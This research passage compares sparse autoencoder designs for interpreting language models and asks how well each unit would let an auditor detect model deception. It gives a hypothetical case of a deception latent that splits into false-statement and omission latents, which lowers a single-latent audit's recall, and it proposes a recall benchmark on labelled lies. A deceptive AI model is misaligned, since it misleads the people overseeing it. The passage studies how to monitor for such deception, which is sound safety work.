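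On GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average strength of the correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. Scores for how closely written descriptions matched the latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. A version with the meta-SAE but no penalty showed no such effect. The strongest penalty made latents fire together more often and greatly increased the error. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting improved description scores by 8.6%, but the dictionaries had not finished training and the co-firing results were mixed.

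The improvement is small, and only 51.6% of matched latents had better description scores than before. Less co-firing is also an ambiguous sign, because absorption reduces it too. An absorption test on the same dictionaries would help rule out absorption as the cause.

### The cost of finer and coarser units

Levinson's examples show how finer latents can spread a concept further. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". A researcher studying "too" in the sense of excess now has a more precise latent, but one who wants every use of the word needs both. The new latents were also no easier to describe, scoring 0.681 and 0.174 compared with 0.727 for the original.

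The same could happen with deception. Suppose a broad latent fires on 100 deceptive answers, of which 60 contain false statements and 40 leave out important facts. If training replaces it with one latent for each kind, the recall of a single-latent audit drops from 100% to at most 60%. But a penalty on bundling could also reduce spread if it stops specific latents from absorbing the general direction. Researchers would have to measure which effect is larger for each concept.

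Coarser units carry the opposite risk, that of combining distinct concepts. One block in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons. These occupy different regions within the block, but a monitor that uses only the length of the block's output would not distinguish "Monday" from "summer". Ablating the whole block to remove weekdays would also affect months, years and seasons. A block for deception might include fiction, jokes and bluffing in card games.

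An auditor could distinguish them by reading the block's individual numbers, but would first need labels to learn which region corresponds to deception. The block limits that search to a few dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi used labelled examples to train their classifier of family members, and they note that interpreting directions within a block often requires manual inspection.

### Which designs have faced a safety test

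The designs have very different evidence behind them.

| Design | Unit | Tests beyond reconstruction | Safety-related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | One latent | Absorption, probing, concept removal | Removing gender from a profession classifier |
| Subspace-aware SAE | A block of directions | Absorption, identifying family members, steering dates | None |
| Graph-regularised SAE | A bank of directions with a controller | Performance on harmless tasks | Refusing harmful requests, including jailbreaks |
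| SAE with a decomposability penalty | One latent | Co-firing and quality of descriptions | None |

Only the graph-regularised SAE has results on a chat model's safety behaviour, and they are about steering the model to refuse, not detecting deception. The Matryoshka test is relevant to bias, but it changes the information a classifier uses rather than what a language model writes.

A more direct comparison for auditing would be to train an ordinary dictionary and each alternative on the same activations, choose the unit in each that best detects deception on one set of labelled lies, and measure its recall on other kinds of lie at a fixed false-alarm rate. Each method would need to use the same number of directions, because a block of six can outperform a single latent just by having more directions. A dense probe trained on the same examples would show how much of the available signal each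 unit had kept.
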